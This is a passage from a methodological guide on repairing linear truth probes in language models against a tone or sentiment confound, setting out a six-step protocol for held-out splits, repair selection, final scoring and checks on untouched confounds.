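Pairs that you used only to choose between repairs are no longer fresh either, because picking the best-scoring repair inflates its score, just as picking the best layer does. A short protocol avoids both problems:

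1. Before you start, divide the facts, templates and sentiment words into three groups, one for training, one for choosing between repairs and one for the final test. If "glorious" and "revolting" are in the training group, they shouldn't appear in the other two.
2. Fit each repair on the training group and choose one using the second group. Fix the layer, token, sign and cut-off at this point.
3. Score the chosen probe once on the final group, in all four combinations of truth and tone. Score the old probe on the same texts, so that you can see whether the repair helped or the new pairs are just easier.
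4. Score both probes on ordinary data as well. Accuracy may drop a little, because the old probe could use tone there and the new one can't. A large drop suggests that the repair also removed part of the target.
5. Test at least one confounding feature that played no part in the repair, such as likelihood or obedience after a repair for tone. About 50 pairs are enough to show a reversal. Read the mistakes too, because a shared property among them may be the next feature to test.
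6. If the probe fails, you can add the failed pairs to the training data, but you then need to write a new final group.
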